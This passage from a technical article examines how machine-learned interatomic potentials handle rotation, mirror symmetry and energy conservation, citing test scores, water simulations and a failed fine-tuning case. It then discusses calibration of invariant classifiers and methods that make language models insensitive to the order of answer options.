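In the rotation test, λ is 0.001 electronvolts (eV) for energy and 0.001 eV/Å for forces. A deviation of 0.0001 scores 0.90, and one of 0.01 scores exp(−10), or 0.00005, which appears in the results as 0.000. The unconstrained transformer that Eissler and colleagues trained had an average force error of about 0.03 eV/Å. A model can therefore score 0.000 even if its rotation error is only a third of its ordinary error, which is roughly the ratio Domina and colleagues measured for PET's direct forces.

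The energy part of the test is even stricter because it covers the whole cluster. If rotating the cluster changes the predicted energy by 0.0005 eV per atom, the total change for 13 atoms is 0.0065 eV, and the score cannot exceed 0.0015. The test clearly separates exact symmetry from learned symmetry, but it hardly distinguishes a model that has learned the symmetry well from one that has learned it badly.

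The overall score is a geometric mean, so this strictness affects it too. Hänseroth and Dreßler replace any score below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², so a potential with thirteen perfect scores and one at this floor gets 10^(−12/14), or about 0.14. PET-OAM-XL is close to this case. The geometric mean of its scores excluding the rotation test is about 0.76, compared with 0.69 for eSEN-30M-OAM. Hänseroth and Dreßler chose the geometric mean because an ordinary average can hide a single failure that ruins a simulation. They also recommend looking at the separate scores, which give a fairer picture of PET.

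Numerical precision complicates the comparison too. Only 14 of the potentials can calculate with 64-bit numbers, and all of them belong to the MACE and DPA families. Their median overall score is 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the 50 potentials that use 32-bit numbers. Rounding errors and coarser measurements lower some of the 32-bit scores, so architecture doesn't explain the whole gap. The tests also used small clusters and crystals of single elements, and a model that learned rotational symmetry from other kinds of structures may follow it less closely on these.

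A high score doesn't mean a potential is accurate. Hänseroth and Dreßler ran the same tests on the Lennard-Jones potential, a textbook formula in which the energy depends only on the distances between pairs of atoms. It scored 0.99 overall, although they consider it a poor description of real materials.

### Potentials that ignore mirror symmetry

Many potentials save computation by building in rotations but not reflections, so their orbit guarantee doesn't cover mirror images. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested this with a crystal whose mirror symmetry makes one component of its shear stress exactly zero. None of the crystal's rotational symmetries forces that component to be zero, so a network that respects only rotations can predict a nonzero value. Two other shear components served as a control, because the crystal's half-turn symmetry forces them to be zero.

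DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 on the rotation test and 0.04 on the mirror test. The unconstrained PET-OAM-XL scored 0.30 on the mirror test, so it had learned mirror symmetry better than several models with rotational symmetry built in. The violations are small. Because λ is one-thousandth of the stress here, a score of 0.15 corresponds to a deviation of roughly 0.2%.

Even a small false stress can matter if the simulated cell is free to change shape, because it keeps pushing in the same direction and slowly tilts the cell. Running the model on both the crystal and its inverted copy and averaging the two stresses restores the exact zero, but doubles the computation.

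### Forces that conserve energy

Rotational symmetry doesn't ensure that a model conserves energy. Suppose a particle at (x, y) in the plane experiences the force (−y, x). At (1, 0) the force is (0, 1), and at (0, 1) it is (−1, 0). Rotating the position by any angle rotates the force by the same angle, so the force is exactly equivariant. But it always pushes the particle anticlockwise. Each anticlockwise lap of a circle with radius 1 adds 2π units of energy, so repeated laps can add energy without limit.

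This force cannot be the negative gradient of any energy, because then a particle that returned to its starting point would also return to its starting energy. Models that calculate F = −∇E rule out such forces by construction. Direct-force models skip the differentiation, which makes them two to three times faster, but they have to learn energy conservation from data.

Energy conservation is harder to learn than rotation. Training can include rotated copies of a molecule, but no transformed copy of an example demonstrates energy conservation. For forces to conserve energy, the matrix that describes how each force component changes with each atomic coordinate must be symmetric. For the force (−y, x), the matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it isn't symmetric. For 30 atoms, the matrix is 90 × 90, and symmetry imposes 4,005 conditions. Bigi and colleagues, in their work on PET, give 8,010,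 which counts each condition twice. They consider checking this matrix during training to require too much computation.

Two versions of ORB-v3 share the same main network, but one outputs forces directly and the other derives them from its predicted energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler stretched a bond and scored how closely the predicted force matched the slope of the predicted energy. Direct forces scored 0.21 and derived forces scored 0.82, which correspond to mismatches of roughly 0.08 and 0.01 eV/Å with the test's λ of 0.05 eV/Å. Both versions scored zero on rotation, so a model can gain consistency between its forces and energy without gaining rotational symmetry.

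Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, studied the consequences in simulations of liquid water. They trained two PET models on the same data, one with derived forces and one with direct forces. Their average force errors were 19.4 and 24.8 meV/Å respectively. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, the water's temperature fluctuated around its starting value with derived forces, but rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with direct forces. Useful simulations can last a thousand picoseconds or more. ORB-v2, a general-purpose model, heated the water about ten times faster than the direct-force PET model.

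Researchers often control the temperature with a *thermostat*, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the average temperature in simulations with the direct-force PET model within about 0.1 degrees of the target. But it also slowed diffusion by a factor of five. A simulation would therefore have to run longer to sample the same range of arrangements, which more than cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

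A thermostat that rescales all the velocities together disturbed the motion much less and also gave nearly the right average temperature. However, the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold. With ORB-v2, the hydrogen was 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen 70 degrees too cold. A user who checked only the average would have missed these errors.

Direct forces worked well as a shortcut. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained a model to produce both direct and derived forces, used the direct ones at most steps, and corrected the motion with derived forces at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, which uses derived forces throughout. The combined simulation took about 20% longer than one using direct forces alone.

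Violations of rotational symmetry are easier to control than violations of energy conservation. Bigi and colleagues recommend giving the model a randomly rotated copy of the structure at every step, which takes almost no extra computation and stops its errors from repeatedly pushing the simulation in the same direction. They also note that many quantum-mechanical programs calculate on a grid of points in space, which slightly breaks rotational symmetry too. For simulations, the evidence for building in energy conservation is therefore stronger than the evidence for building in rotational symmetry.

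### A potential that kept its symmetries and failed

A model can respect rotations and reflections, derive its forces from an energy, and still behave unpredictably. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a small version of MACE, which has both properties, on 572 structures of molybdenum disulfide with some sulphur atoms missing. They compared three methods of fine-tuning (continuing a model's training on a narrower task): changing all the weights, adding small trainable matrices while keeping the original weights fixed (LoRA), and training on the new structures together with some of the original data.

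All three methods lowered the force error on new structures of this material. Hänseroth and Dreßler then simulated a crystal made of rings of eight sulphur atoms, which is chemically related to the training material but not part of the new data:

| Model | Force error (eV/Å) | Overall score | Simulation of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | larger than the others | 0.91 | completed |
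| All weights free | 0.055 | 0.04 | failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | completed |
| Together with original data | 0.151 | 0.99 | completed |

The model with the lowest force error heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and then produced non-finite coordinates. It still passed the tests of rotation, mirror symmetry and agreement between energy and force, but failed on properties that the architecture doesn't enforce, such as that the joint interaction of three atoms should fade as one of them moves away. The crystal probably heated up because fine-tuning created false energy minima for arrangements absent from the new data. Atoms moving into such a minimum speed up even if the forces conserve energy.

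This is one failure among four models, so it doesn't establish how often such failures happen or how reliably the tests predict them. The LoRA model had the lowest smoothness score of the four, 0.20, and its simulation still ran normally. But the failure does show that low test errors, exact symmetry and energy conservation together don't guarantee a stable simulation.

### Worst cases and confidence

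Exact invariance is most useful against an adversary who can choose the transformation. If the model gives the same answer in every orientation, the adversary cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one by changing the orientation. For example, Michaeli and colleagues' alias-free image network lost no accuracy under the worst cyclic shift, while the ordinary network lost more than eight percentage points.

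Noise, blur and changes of brightness usually move an input to a different orbit, where this protection no longer applies. For example, a function that sums all the pixels and multiplies the total by 1,000 is invariant to quarter-turns, but it magnifies any change in brightness a thousandfold. Canonicalisation can even add such sensitivity, because a tiny change in the input can change the chosen pose abruptly.

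Users may also want to know how far to trust a model's confidence. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it gives each of a set of pictures a 75% chance of showing a dog, about 75% of them should show one. An invariant classifier is equally confident about a picture in every orientation, but that confidence can be too high or too low.

Making a classifier invariant can spoil its calibration. Suppose half of all pictures show dogs, and half of each kind are upside down. A network classifies every upright picture correctly with certainty and gives every upside-down one a 50% chance of showing a dog. It is perfectly calibrated. Averaging its probabilities over both orientations of each picture gives 75% for every dog and 25% for every other picture. The mean squared error falls from 0.125 to 0.0625, and the classifier can now identify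 every dog. But it is no longer calibrated, because every picture given a 75% chance shows a dog.

### The order of answer options

For a multiple-choice question with K options, the relevant group is the K! orders in which the options can appear. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compare a model's average accuracy over these orders with its *worst-case accuracy*, the share of questions it answers correctly in every order. If a model answers a four-option question correctly in 18 of the 24 orders, that question counts as 75% towards its average accuracy and 0% towards its worst-case accuracy. The two measures are equal for an exactly invariant model.

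*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which requires that a model's total performance on a dataset stay about the same when the order changes. A model could meet this condition and still get different questions right in different orders.

Liu and colleagues tested ten *decision models*, which assign a probability to each option and are often used in larger systems, for example to choose an agent's next action. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. One commercial system lost 2.2% with four options but 55.8% with 151. Errors also built up over several decisions. On web tasks, the most robust model kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth. These figures probably understate the problem, because Liu and colleagues tried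 only K of the K! possible orders for each question with K options.

Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM changes a transformer in two ways so that its output doesn't depend on the order of the options. One change is to the position numbers. An ordinary language model numbers its tokens (pieces of text) consecutively, so the second option has higher numbers than the first. Set-LLM starts every option at the same number, so the numbers show the order of words within an option but not the order of the options.

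Position numbers alone don't identify which words belong to the same option. If one option says "Paris is great" and another "London is awful", swapping the adjectives leaves the same words at the same positions. Set-LLM therefore also prevents the tokens of one option from attending to those of another. The text that follows can attend to all the options, so the model can still compare them before it answers.

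Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge with and without these changes:

| Method | Runs for four options | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Majority vote of the ordinary model over all orders | 24 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Set-LLM | 1 | 57.8% | 57.8% |

With additional training on general instructions, Set-LLM reached 65.0%. Across five models and four datasets, all with this training, it had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary model in all 20 cases and higher average accuracy in 18. The models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and they needed further training to work with the new design. Exact invariance also required 32-bit arithmetic at test time, which is slower. With lower precision, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding and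 sometimes the answer.

Liu and colleagues found that a similar design, *tree attention*, was the best of eight remedies. Each option can attend to the question but not to other options, and the model scores all of them in one run. Training with tree attention gave the same average accuracy as the ordinary design. Adding it to a trained model without retraining reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Encoding each option separately from the question is also exactly invariant but lowered accuracy substantially.

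Training on reordered options had little effect, whereas training on rotated structures works well for PET. The number of transformations may partly explain the difference, since ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders. It can't fully explain it, because the models were also sensitive to order with only four options.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) applies the same principle to recommendation systems in which a language model ranks a list of films or books. Its order-invariant model produced almost exactly the same ranking when the list was reordered, and its rankings remained competitive in quality.

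The benefit depends on how certain the model is. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier suggestion that the order of options matters most when a model is undecided between its top two or three. It also cites a test of four models in which position had a detectable effect only when their accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors to detect an effect.

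Order invariance can also be the wrong symmetry. An option such as "both of the above" changes meaning when it is moved, and later documents in a set may correct earlier ones. In such cases, a model that ignores order gives the same answer however the items are arranged, but lacks information it needs to answer correctly.
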